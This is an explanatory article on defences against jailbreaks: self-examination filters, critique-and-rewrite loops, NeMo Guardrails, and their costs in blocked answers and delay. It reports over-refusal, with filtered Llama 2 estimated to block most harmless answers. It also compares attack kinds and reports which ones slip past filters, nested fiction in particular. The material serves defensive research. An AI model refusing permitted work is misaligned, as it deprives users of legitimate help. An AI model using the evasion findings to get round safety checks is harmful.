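Kim and colleagues used a reward model to score the helpfulness of safe answers to jailbreak prompts. Llama 2 chat scored 2.0. Starling scored 4.5 without rewriting and 4.2 with it, and Zephyr scored 5.0 without rewriting and 5.4 with it. But the scores without rewriting are for drafts that were safe from the start, while the scores with rewriting are for drafts that became safe only after it, so the two sets cover different prompts. GPT-4 also compared rewritten answers from Starling and Llama 2 chat, and rated Starling's as good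 or better in nearly 78% of cases. Human raters agreed so little with each other and with GPT-4 that the researchers considered the human ratings unreliable.

Blocking a draft is safer than rewriting it when the request has no harmless version. If the model rewrites dangerous instructions, anything it fails to remove reaches the user, whereas a block notice contains none of the draft. A service could combine the two methods by rewriting a flagged draft, checking the new version, and blocking it if it still fails.

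### How rewriting goes wrong

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique-and-rewrite loop on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the loop, not from earlier safety training. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them once.

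The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, a version of Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason, produced no harmful revisions in several categories of request. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques often failed to notice the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, so a model asked for constructive criticism can evidently misunderstand what kind of improvement it should suggest.

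Llama 3.1 failed in another way. It often identified the problem, but added warnings to the answer instead of removing the harmful content. The revision sounds more responsible than the draft, but someone who wants the dangerous information can ignore the warnings. A grader that judges by tone might count such an answer as a success.

The models that missed the harm retained some knowledge of it. Qwen2.5 still answered 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. But when asked whether a described action was wrong, it almost always answered no, and its accuracy on a test of everyday morality fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance. Removing refusals had damaged Qwen2.5 more than it damaged the Llama models, which may partly explain its poor critiques, and an unmodified Qwen2.5 might do better.

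A model may also make the opposite mistake and edit an answer that was harmless. It may report a fault that isn't there if the instruction assumes one, as in *Constitutional AI*, but it may overlook a real fault if the instruction leaves the question open. Chacón Menke and Tan asked their models to identify whether an answer was harmful and to recommend refusing "if necessary". They had found in earlier trials that this phrase, together with a list of types of harm, kept the models from altering harmless answers.

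More recent methods separate the decision to revise from the critique. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, run the loop on live answers and put the whole constitution into the context before the model writes its draft. The model then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. The software asks for a critique and revision only if

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ) < τ

where s₁ to sₖ are the ratings on the k principles and τ is a threshold, which Bell and colleagues set at 3. Suppose the note to the flatmate gets 5 for answering the request, 4 for brevity and 2 for politeness. The lowest rating is below 3, so the model revises the note. An average would have been 3.7, and the insult would have passed. If politeness had scored 3, the software would have delivered the draft unchanged.

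This saves computation and leaves good answers unchanged. Bell and colleagues report that their method made GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral models follow the given principles better, without significantly affecting their results on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The gain was greatest for rare but serious violations. The researchers argue that models are better at noticing when a response breaks a principle than at writing a response that follows every principle from the start.

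*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar step, in which the model must choose between "KEEP" and "REVISE" before it criticises the draft. If it chooses to revise, it is then told to identify the draft's strengths as well as its weaknesses and to avoid over-correcting. Both methods avoid making the model look for faults in every draft, but if the model first judges a harmful draft acceptable, it skips the critique and the user receives the draft unchanged.

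## What did other researchers find when they tested the filter?

A loop that first decides whether a draft needs revision depends on the same judgement as the self-examination filter. Phute and colleagues tested that judgement on 100 responses from each of two models, and much of their material was easy to recognise. Since 2024, other groups have tested the filter against stronger attacks and measured its effect on answers to ordinary questions. Most used it as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it, and it may perform better than it did in their tests.

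### Six kinds of attack

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, tested the filter on Vicuna 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Their own method acts while the model is writing. They fine-tune a safer copy of the model, and for the first two tokens of each answer they replace each token's original probability p with p + 3 · (p′ − p), where p′ is its probability in the safer copy. They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

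They based the attack success rate on a search for refusal phrases and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The table gives the attack success rate, with the average harm rating in brackets.

| Kind of attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with filter | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% (4.70) | 12% (1.40) | 32% (2.48) | 12% (1.56) |
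| Prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 88% (4.92) | 4% (1.14) | 2% (1.08) | 0% (1.04) |
| Prompt refined by another language model | 88% (4.66) | 12% (1.60) | 18% (1.18) | 0% (1.04) |
| Nested fiction | 100% (3.62) | 88% (3.00) | 10% (1.18) | 2% (1.10) |
| Semi-automatically written prompts | 83% (4.18) | 16% (1.44) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
| Templates collected online | 40% (3.63) | 12% (1.44) | 0% (1.06) | 0% (1.03) |

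On Vicuna, which has weak safety training, the filter cut the average attack success rate from 83% to 24%. The best of the five other existing defences, which has a language model paraphrase the user's prompt, reduced the average to 51%. SafeDecoding, the new defence in the comparison, reduced it to 4%.

The first row covers a case missing from the original test, because Phute and colleagues never got a suffix attack to work. In this test, the attack succeeded on every request to the undefended Vicuna, and the filter stopped most of the resulting answers. Llama 2 already refused most of the attacks, so the filter had fewer harmful answers to stop. On that model, it helped most against suffixes and refined prompts.

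Three of the attacks used only 50 harmful requests each, so the difference between 4% and 12% on Vicuna could be due to chance. The 88% for nested fiction is far above both.

### Why does nested fiction get through?

The nested-fiction attack wraps a request in layers of story, which can carry over into the draft response. A filter asked whether that draft "contains harmful content" may well treat it as a story about characters with a plan, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Every other existing defence they tried on Vicuna did even worse than the filter, with an attack success rate of 100%.

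The 88% probably overstates the danger. GPT-4 rated the undefended answers to this attack at 3.62, well below the ratings for other attacks that succeeded about as often. Some of the stories presumably contained little anyone could use, and the phrase search counted them as successes because they included no refusal.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with more models and attacks in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Their own method, D-STT, makes every answer start with a token that normally begins the model's refusals, almost always "I". They followed the set-up of Xu and colleagues closely, and three of their results for the filter on Vicuna are identical to the earlier ones (4%, 12% and 88%). This overlap confirms that the earlier figures can be reproduced, but adds little independent evidence. The other models and attacks are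 new. The table shows how the filter changed the attack success rate for five of the eight attacks.

| Kind of attack | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 88% → 4% | 18% → 0% | 66% → 28% |
| Nested fiction | 100% → 88% | 84% → 60% | 86% → 86% |
| Request nested in another scenario | 100% → 88% | 96% → 60% | 78% → 22% |
| Automatically altered templates | 50% → 22% | 52% → 18% | 30% → 20% |
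| Instructions not to refuse | 88% → 30% | 64% → 32% | 14% → 10% |

On Gemma 2, the filter made no difference to nested fiction attacks, and the harm rating stayed at 3.32. On Qwen2.5, it stopped fewer than a third of them. Vicuna is therefore not the only model with this weakness. But Gemma 2 caught most of the answers to the other nested attack, which shows that a filter's success against one kind of disguise is weak evidence that it will work against another.

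### What happened to ordinary answers

A filter that blocks everything would score perfectly in both tables. To check for this, Xu and colleagues used two sets of ordinary requests. MT-Bench covers eight kinds of task, including writing, role-play, mathematics and coding, and a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Just-Eval has 800 varied instructions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement.

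With the filter, Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.48, and Llama 2's fell from 6.38 to 1.31. Xu and colleagues conclude that the filter often misclassified harmless answers as harmful.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how often. If every blocked answer gets the lowest grade, 1, and the remaining answers keep their former average, then

share blocked = (score without filter − score with filter) / (score without filter − 1)

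For Llama 2 on MT-Bench, this gives 5.07 / 5.38, or about 94%. The next table shows the same calculation for both tests, using only the helpfulness grade for Just-Eval because a notice saying that the model can't answer is clear but unhelpful. Llama 2 with the filter still scored 3.03 for clarity.

| Test | Model | Without filter | With filter | Estimated share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Xu and colleagues | Vicuna | 6.70 | 6.48 | 4% |
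| MT-Bench, Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 | 6.38 | 1.31 | 94% |
| Just-Eval, Xu and colleagues | Vicuna | 4.25 | 4.21 | 1% |
| Just-Eval, Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 | 4.15 | 1.50 | 84% |
| Just-Eval, Gu and colleagues | Llama 2 | 3.99 | 1.24 | 92% |

Gu and colleagues also averaged all five Just-Eval grades for Llama 2, the only model on which they ran this test. The average fell from 4.112 to 1.738 with the filter. Both groups thus found that Llama 2 with the filter was nearly useless. This helps explain its low attack success rates, since a model that withholds nine answers in ten will withhold most of the harmful ones too.

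The filter also made answers slower. Xu and colleagues compared the average time per token with and without each defence, using a mixture of attacks and ordinary requests. With the filter, each token took on average 1.18 times as long on Vicuna and 1.45 times as long on Llama 2, so a 10-second answer would take about 12 and 14.5 seconds. The ratios for the same two models were 1.07 and 1.03 with SafeDecoding, and 1.80 and 2.15 with paraphrasing the prompt.

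### Why did Llama 2 block so much?

Phute and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 9% for Llama 2 on its own responses, which is hard to reconcile with an estimated 84% to 94%. The experiments differ in several ways that could each explain part of the gap. None of the researchers tested these explanations, though each could be tested with little effort.

One difference is that the 9% comes from a prompt with the question after the draft, while the prompt that Xu and colleagues print has the question first. Their results should therefore be compared with the original rates for that order, which were 42% on Llama 2's own responses and 80% on GPT-3.5's. The 80% is close to the new estimates. Running MT-Bench again with the question last would show how much the order matters.

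The software may also have misread some verdicts. Phute and colleagues sorted Llama 2's replies by hand, but Xu and colleagues blocked a draft whenever the reply contained "Yes, this is harmful". If Llama 2 repeated both permitted answers before choosing "no", this rule would have blocked a draft that the model classified as harmless. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether this happened.

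A third possible explanation is the system prompt. Both groups gave Llama 2 a long system prompt that warns against harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous and illegal content. If the software also sent this prompt with the filter's question, the model could have been more likely to label text harmful. Vicuna, which had a short system prompt describing a helpful assistant, raised few false alarms.

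The answers may also have been harder to judge. The 800 instructions were varied, and some mention crime, illness or weapons for good reasons, which leaves more room for error than easy harmless texts do.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

Llama 2 can be a much better judge than these results suggest. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a similar filter with a different prompt. They told the model that it was a "self-monitoring security officer" and asked whether the content was "safe" or "unsafe". Llama 2 judged answers from three models, each given 100 safe instructions, and raised no false alarms.

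The printed version of this prompt, which the researchers used with Vicuna, also puts the instruction before the text. If Llama 2's version was similar, putting the question first doesn't always cause false alarms, and the wording may matter more. But the safe instructions, such as brewing coffee, drawing a portrait and planning a camping trip, were very easy cases. Testing both prompts on Llama 2 with the same answers would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the answers.

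Brown and colleagues compared three versions of the harm filter, which they call the evaluator. One read only the user's request, one read only the answer, and one read both. Checking both takes the most compute, and checking only the request takes the least, because the response generator doesn't answer requests that the evaluator rejects.

Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote the answers, and Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 served as evaluators. The researchers attacked them by adding optimised suffixes to 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the evaluator let the answer through and the answer contained no refusal words.

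Without a check, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, 89% to Mistral and 45% to Llama 2. With any of the four language models as evaluator, the rate fell to nearly zero in all three versions. When Vicuna and Llama 2 judged their own answers without seeing the requests, Vicuna let through none of the attacks and Llama 2 let through 1%. The small open models mostly did as well as GPT-4.

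The evaluators that read the request may have reached their zero rates by reacting to the suffix instead of the harm. When Brown and colleagues added suffixes to harmless requests, the four language models rejected between 68% and 100% of them. Vicuna rejected 91% even when the added text was only the meaningless string from which the optimisation starts, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 rejected no requests with that string. The researchers note that it's unclear what a model should do with a harmless request that carries an attack string. The results for answers alone are better evidence that the models recognised harm, because the evaluator normally doesn't receive the suffix in those tests.

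Vicuna raised more false alarms on safe material when it had more context. Its scores correspond to 1 to 4 false alarms per 100 answers when it read the answers alone, and 8 to 13 when it also read the requests. All the requests in this test were harmless, so the extra text can't have revealed a real danger. A longer prompt may be harder for a small model to judge.

Moderation services, which companies offer for labelling text automatically, did much worse against the suffixes. When the mid-2024 versions of these services checked Vicuna's answers, attacks succeeded 86% of the time with OpenAI's service, 60% with Perspective API and 56% with Microsoft's Azure service. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective API, which was not designed to recognise instructions for a crime.

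Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, did worse than the ordinary Llama 3 model Meta built it on, but it's unclear how much worse because the paper's figures conflict. In one table, 83% of attacks succeeded when Llama Guard 2 read both the request and the answer. Its F1 score in the same setting, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 84 out of 100. That is far too high for a filter that let most attacks through.

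Attacks aimed at both the response generator and the evaluator partly succeeded, but fewer harmful answers got through than without a defence. The study covered only English text and suffix attacks, not nested fiction, the disguise the original filter handled worst.

### Results on newer models

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Phute and colleagues' filter on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Their test was much larger than the earlier ones, using seven kinds of jailbreaks built from 520 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 graded the answers. The filter lowered the average attack success rate from 69% to 20% on Qwen2.5 and from 88% to 6% on Mistral.

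Mistral has weaker safety training than Qwen2.5 and complied with more attacks, but it was better at catching its own harmful answers. How readily a model refuses is therefore a poor guide to how well it filters. The gap was widest for an attack that disguises the request, which still succeeded 59% of the time on Qwen2.5 with the filter, but only 6% on Mistral.

Neither model lost much usefulness. The average Just-Eval grade fell by 3% on Qwen2.5 and 6% on Mistral, and accuracy in school mathematics barely changed. If we apply the earlier estimate to the helpfulness grades, the filter blocked about 6% of answers on Qwen2.5 and 9% on Mistral. These results and those for Vicuna suggest that the collapse was due to Llama 2, or to how researchers prompted it, rather than to the method in general.

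The results for Qwen2.5 also show how much the grader matters. Under the genetic-algorithm attack, Gu and colleagues counted only 18% of the undefended answers as successes using their phrase search, although GPT-4 gave those answers an average harm rating of 4.34 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues, using Llama Guard 3, measured an 86% success rate for the same kind of attack. Each group generated its own prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but the high harm rating suggests that the phrase search missed many successful attacks. Many of the answers probably contained a phrase from the refusal list along with the harmful content.

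Zhao and colleagues' own method, SafeProbing, checks an answer while the model is writing it, without asking the model a question. At a random fifth of the steps in writing an answer, the software temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished text and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the phrase is likely enough, the software stops the answer. On three of the attacks, SafeProbing stopped an average of 90% of attempts on Qwen2.5 without any extra training, compared with 66% for the filter. It also blocked 23 requests from XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game.

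With a version of Qwen2.5 that the researchers had trained for the task, probing throughout the answer stopped 96% of attempts at one attack, while probing only at the end stopped 29%. The self-examination filter also acts at the end, but it stopped 88% of attempts at the same attack. The filter checks the draft in a new context, while the probe comes directly after the jailbreak and the answer. This fits the idea that a model judges a text more accurately when it no longer has to continue it, but the methods differ in too many other ways to prove it.

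In the most recent test, from September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 4B, run as agents that can plan, use tools and store information. One defence, Self-Eval, is probably a version of the same filter, since Zhao and colleagues use almost the same name for it. On Llama 3.1, it reduced the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 34% to 18%. This was a smaller improvement than in most earlier tests, and other defences brought the rate below 6%.

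Self-Eval nevertheless ranked first on Llama 3.1 in a score that weighted safety, usefulness and efficiency equally. But it was only slightly ahead of no defence, at 97.1 to 96.5, and on Qwen3.5 it ranked below no defence. The safety part of the score came from plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. The undefended models already refused nearly all of the plain requests, so there was little for any defence to improve.

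With Self-Eval, Llama 3.1 also refused fewer harmless requests, 5.2% instead of 8.0%. A filter that can only block answers can't lower the refusal rate. Random variation between runs most likely explains the difference, which is 7 requests out of 250.

Mia and colleagues point out that a defence can make an agent's final answer safe while the agent's plans, stored memories or use of tools remain unsafe. Tests on chatbots can't reveal this limit. If an agent has already sent a harmful email, a filter that reads its closing message can't stop it.

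## What does self-screening cost in blocked answers and delay?

Tests of a harm filter usually contain about as many harmful drafts as harmless ones. In ordinary use, harmful drafts are rare, so even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag far more harmless drafts than harmful ones.

Suppose a service drafts a million answers, 1,000 of them harmful. Its filter has a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.09, the rates Phute and colleagues measured when Llama 2 judged its own text and the question about harm came after the text. The filter catches 980 harmful answers and misses 20. It also blocks 9% of the 999,000 harmless answers, or 89,910, so only about 1% of the answers it blocks are harmful.

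Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the precision of the filter:

precision = TPR · b / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b))

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and b is the base rate, the share of drafts that are harmful. In the example, b is 0.001. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless drafts, b is 0.5, and the same filter's precision is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.09), or 92%.

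The next table shows how the result for a million answers depends on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful drafts caught | Harmless drafts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 980 | 89,910 | 1.1% |
| 2% | 980 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 999 | 49.5% |

For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of drafts that are harmful. A small test can't show that a filter is this good. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 harmless drafts with no false alarms. Phute and colleagues used 50 from each model. Even the 9% may be optimistic, since Llama 2's score on MT-Bench's ordinary tasks fell sharply when Xu and colleagues added the filter.

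A filter with low precision can still be worth having. In the first row of the table, it blocks about 92 harmless drafts for every harmful one. This is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than 92 missing answers, which is plausible for instructions to make a weapon but not for a mildly rude remark. Low precision matters more if the service also punishes users. If it suspended an account after every flag, about 99% of its suspensions would follow a harmless answer.

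For an individual user, the false positive rate matters more than the precision. If a model generates 20 harmless answers for someone, the chance that it blocks at least one is 85% at a false positive rate of 9%, and 33% at 2%. This assumes that every harmless answer is equally likely to be blocked, but a nurse who asks about overdoses would probably have many more answers blocked than someone who asks for recipes.

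### NeMo Guardrails

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is software that sits between the user and the model. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes two checks that a developer can switch on. The input check prompts a language model to judge whether the user's request would make a model break its moderation policies. If the request passes, the model writes a draft, and the output check prompts a language model with the question, "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?"

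Like the self-examination filter, the output check leaves out the user's request and puts the question after the draft, the order that gave Llama 2 fewer false alarms. But its question is broader, because a draft has to be legal, ethical and harmless to pass. A harsh restaurant review is legal and arguably ethical, but a strict judge could call it harmful to the owner.

Rebedea and colleagues also had to turn the model's reply into a verdict automatically, which Phute and colleagues did by hand. The code in their paper blocks the draft if the letters "no" appear anywhere in the reply. This works for a one-word reply, but if the model wrote that the output is "legal, ethical and not harmful", the code would block a draft the model had approved, because "not" contains "no". If the reply doesn't contain those letters, the code delivers the draft, even if the reply makes no sense.

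The researchers tested the checks on 200 requests. Half were harmful requests from an Anthropic dataset, chosen at random from those most successful at getting inappropriate answers from a model. The other half were ordinary requests from a second Anthropic dataset. In the table, "none" means the model had no added checks and blocked a request only by refusing it.

| Model | Checks | Harmful requests blocked | Helpful requests blocked |
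|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | about 99% | 2% |

Rebedea and colleagues don't report figures for the output check alone. With text-davinci-003, adding the output check to the input check blocked another ten of the 100 harmful requests and another two of the 100 helpful ones. These samples are small, so two blocked requests out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%.

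The older model gained far more from the checks than gpt-3.5-turbo, which already refused 93% of the harmful requests. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the checks stopped about six more harmful requests and two helpful ones. That looks worthwhile on a test with equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. But if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the checks would stop about 60 more harmful requests per million while blocking nearly 20,000 helpful ones, or 333 helpful requests for each additional harmful one. As a model gets better at refusing harmful requests, the checks stop fewer additional ones but don't block helpful requests any less often.

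Rebedea and colleagues recommend using such checks together with a model's own safety training, not as the only protection.

### Adjusting the threshold

If a filter uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as in self-diagnosis, the developer can raise its threshold for blocking to reduce false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the true positive rate from 0.98 to 0.90 and the false positive rate from 0.09 to 0.01. Among the million answers, the filter would then miss 80 more harmful drafts but block 79,920 fewer harmless ones.

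The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. If delivering a harmful answer is k times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and p is the probability that the draft is harmful, then blocking is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The threshold is 10% when k = 9 and 1% when k = 99. The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in ten drafts rated 10% is harmful. The probabilities a language model assigns to "Yes" and "No" may not be accurate in this sense, so the developer would have to compare them with human judgements of real drafts, in which harm is as rare as it will be in use.

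### Defining harm more narrowly

Rebedea and colleagues point out that organisations disagree about which outputs are acceptable, and that a developer can rewrite the screening question to match their view. A service for novelists could ask only about instructions for real crimes and allow violent scenes. The researchers didn't measure how many false alarms a narrower question would prevent.

A longer definition of harm isn't necessarily narrower. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) gave four general-purpose language models three sets of instructions for recognising harmful requests. The short version lists ten forbidden categories, the detailed version defines each category and gives examples, and the third also tells the model to reason through four steps before deciding. The instructions printed in the paper cover users' requests, not a model's own drafts,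 so the results are only indirect evidence about self-screening.

One of their test sets, PHTest, consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers report results as F1 scores. If every request in a set is harmless, the share that a judge lets through is F1 / (2 − F1). The table uses this formula to estimate the share of PHTest requests that each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Short instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed, with reasoning |
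|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 8% | 30% |
| Mistral Large | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 23% | 25% |

More detailed instructions never reduced false alarms by much, and for Mistral Large they more than doubled them. But they improved all four models' scores on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, where GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The added detail evidently made the judges stricter. The detailed instructions also cover many kinds of content, including content that encourages people to drink alcohol or smoke. A developer who wants fewer false alarms would therefore do better to remove categories than to explain them at greater length.

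### Rewriting instead of refusing

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared refusing with rewriting, using the same judge for both. The judge is a small network attached to a large language model and trained to recognise harm from the model's internal state. It has about 13 million parameters when attached to Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion. Because it doesn't answer a question in words, its error rates can't stand in for those of a prompted harm filter, but the comparison still shows how much the response to a flag matters.

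The judge scores each step of an answer as the system produces it. If the score is too low, SafeSpec deletes the step and adds a reminder for the model to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. It then samples 20 new versions of the step and keeps the one the judge rates safest.

On Qwen3-32B, refusing at the first flag cut the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak from 65% to 1%, but it also made the model refuse 73% of the questions in XSTest, the set of safe questions that sound dangerous. With rewriting, 7% of the attacks succeeded and the model refused 10% of the safe questions. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, switching from refusing to rewriting cut refusals of safe questions from 64% to 12% and raised attack success from 2% to 7%.

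The 73% is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.32 flags per question that Xu, Zhang and colleagues report on XSTest in the same paper. With that average, at most 32% of the questions can have received any flag, so refusing at every flag shouldn't have affected 73% of them. They don't explain the difference. The general pattern doesn't depend on the 73%, though. They also tried a separate guard model with 0.6 billion parameters that checked finished answers. When the system refused every time this model found harm, it refused 22% of the safe questions.

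Rewriting still requires choosing a threshold. In SafeSpec, each step needs a safety score of at least 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced the number of successful attacks, but the system refused noticeably more harmless requests and did worse on ordinary tasks.

### Reading is fast and writing is slow

All these methods also take time, mostly to generate text. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to run 400 times to write a 400-token answer. It can process the tokens of a finished draft together because they are all already there.

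Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, relies on models reading faster than they write. A small model quickly writes a few tokens, and a large model checks them together instead of writing them itself.

A rough formula for the time a method needs is

time in seconds = R / 5,000 + W / 50

where R is the number of tokens that the model reads and W is the number it writes one after another. The speeds of 5,000 and 50 tokens a second are assumptions, and real speeds vary widely with the model and the hardware. At these speeds, writing a 400-token answer takes 8 seconds. The table compares three ways of checking it.

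| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written in sequence | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 400 | 8.0 s |
| One yes-or-no check | 440 | 405 | 8.2 s |
| One critique and one revision | 1,100 | 900 | 18.2 s |
| Tree search | 36,000 | 1,320 | 33.6 s |

For the yes-or-no check, the model reads the draft and a 40-token question, then writes a five-token verdict. This adds about 2% to the response time. The model could check an answer many times in less time than it takes to write a second one.

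With critique and revision, the model writes a 100-token critique and then a whole new answer, which more than doubles the total time. Almost all of the extra time is spent writing. The loop adds much less time on average if only flagged drafts go through it. At the 9% flag rate of the first example, the yes-or-no check and the rewrites add an average of 1.1 seconds per answer, most of it spent rewriting harmless drafts.

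For the tree search, suppose the model builds the answer in 40 pieces of ten tokens and needs three rounds of search for each piece. In each round, it writes several ten-token continuations in parallel, reads about 300 tokens to evaluate the text, and gives a one-token verdict. Each round takes 0.28 seconds, so all 120 rounds take 33.6 seconds. Each additional round per piece would add about 11 seconds.

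These estimates leave out fixed overhead, such as starting a new call to the model, and assume a fairly long answer. A refusal of 20 tokens takes 0.4 seconds to write, so a check that adds 0.1 seconds makes it more than a quarter slower. Short answers may be one reason Xu and colleagues measured a slowdown of more than 2% from the filter. Phute and colleagues describe their filter as faster than methods that repeatedly generate text, which fits the table, but they didn't time it.

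Extra computation does not always add much delay. If enough hardware is available, a model can write ten answers in parallel in little more time than it needs for one, though the service still has to pay for the extra computation.

### The wait for the first word

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each word as soon as the model writes it. A check on the finished draft prevents this, because the service can't show any text until the check is complete. At 50 tokens a second, a user who would have seen the first word almost at once has to wait 8 seconds for a 400-token answer and 40 seconds for a 2,000-token one. Even for the longer answer, the check itself takes only a fraction of a second, so a faster harm filter would hardly shorten the wait.

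If a service streams text before the filter has finished checking it, the user may read or copy a harmful part before the filter flags it and the service removes it. This would defeat the main purpose of screening.

The service could instead check the answer in pieces. If it checks after every 50 tokens, the first piece appears after about 1.1 seconds. However, a 400-token answer then needs eight checks. If each check has a false positive rate of 2% and the errors are independent, 15% of harmless answers will trigger at least one false alarm. The early checks are also based on less information, because the first 50 tokens of a chemistry answer may be harmless whether the rest describes a school experiment or a bomb.

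RAIN takes much longer in total, but a service could start displaying its answer sooner, because each piece is final once the search has settled on it. In the example above, the first ten tokens would be ready in less than a second, and the rest would follow at about 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With a yes-or-no check on the finished draft, the same user would see nothing for 8.2 seconds and then get the whole answer. But if a harmful piece got through RAIN's search, the user would see it immediately.

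### RAIN's measured cost

Li and colleagues timed RAIN on three models with questions from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B, and 3.78 times with LLaMA 2 70B. An answer that normally takes 8 seconds would take 30 to 35 seconds. Picking the best of 500 complete answers took 500 times as long as writing one, so the 8-second answer would take more than an hour.

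Li and colleagues observe that the extra time shrinks as models become safer, but they don't say why. The likely reason is that a safer model generates good continuations more often and so reaches RAIN's threshold for ending the search sooner. Larger models also score their own text more accurately, which may help because a mistaken bad score for a harmless continuation prolongs the search.

If this explanation is right, there is a limit to how far the delay can fall. RAIN runs a minimum number of rounds for every piece of text, even if the model never writes anything harmful, so a user who asks for a recipe still waits through most of the search. The researchers didn't time the 7B models, which were least able to judge their own text and may have needed more rounds.

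### The threefold cost of NeMo Guardrails

Rebedea and colleagues report that their toolkit takes about three times as long as an ordinary call to the model, and costs about three times as much. The increase comes from the three calls the toolkit makes to steer a conversation, not from its output check. In the first call, the model summarises the user's request in a standard phrase, such as "ask about capabilities". In the second, it generates the next step in the conversation, unless the developer has already specified one. In the third, it writes the reply. Each call uses the result of the one before, so they can't run at the same time.

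An output check adds a fourth call to these three. It should take much less time than any call that writes a full reply, because it only has to produce "yes" or "no".

### Checks that take seconds

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues measured how long checks took with classifiers, moderation services from several companies, and general-purpose language models given written instructions. On harmless requests, the fastest classifiers took less than 0.1 seconds per check. The language models took 0.6 to 2.2 seconds with short instructions and 1.8 to 8.9 seconds when they had to reason first. For GPT-4o, reasoning raised the time from 0.97 to 4.3 seconds.

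These times are much longer than the 0.2 seconds in the worked example, partly because even the short instructions require a structured verdict followed by a separate line of text, so the model has to write more than one word. Calling a company's model over the internet may also add waiting time. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-4o could write about 170 tokens of reasoning in its additional 3.3 seconds.

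A service can limit this delay by having the model reason only about drafts that a quick check has flagged. If the quick check flags 9% of drafts and reasoning takes 4.3 seconds, reasoning adds an average of 0.4 seconds per draft. This second check could also clear some false alarms, but not all of them, because a model that misunderstood a draft the first time may misunderstand it again. In the PHTest results, reasoning made false alarms more common, so a developer would have to test whether the second check helps.

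Moving a single judge's threshold to miss less harm makes a system less useful or less convenient, but switching to a better judge may not. The paper's title refers to the hypothesis that this trade-off is unavoidable. In the paper's own results, Enkrypt AI's moderation service was faster than Guardrails AI's and scored higher on all ten test sets. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so this comparison needs an independent check, but if it holds, it is a counterexample to the hypothesis.

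### Checking one claim at a time

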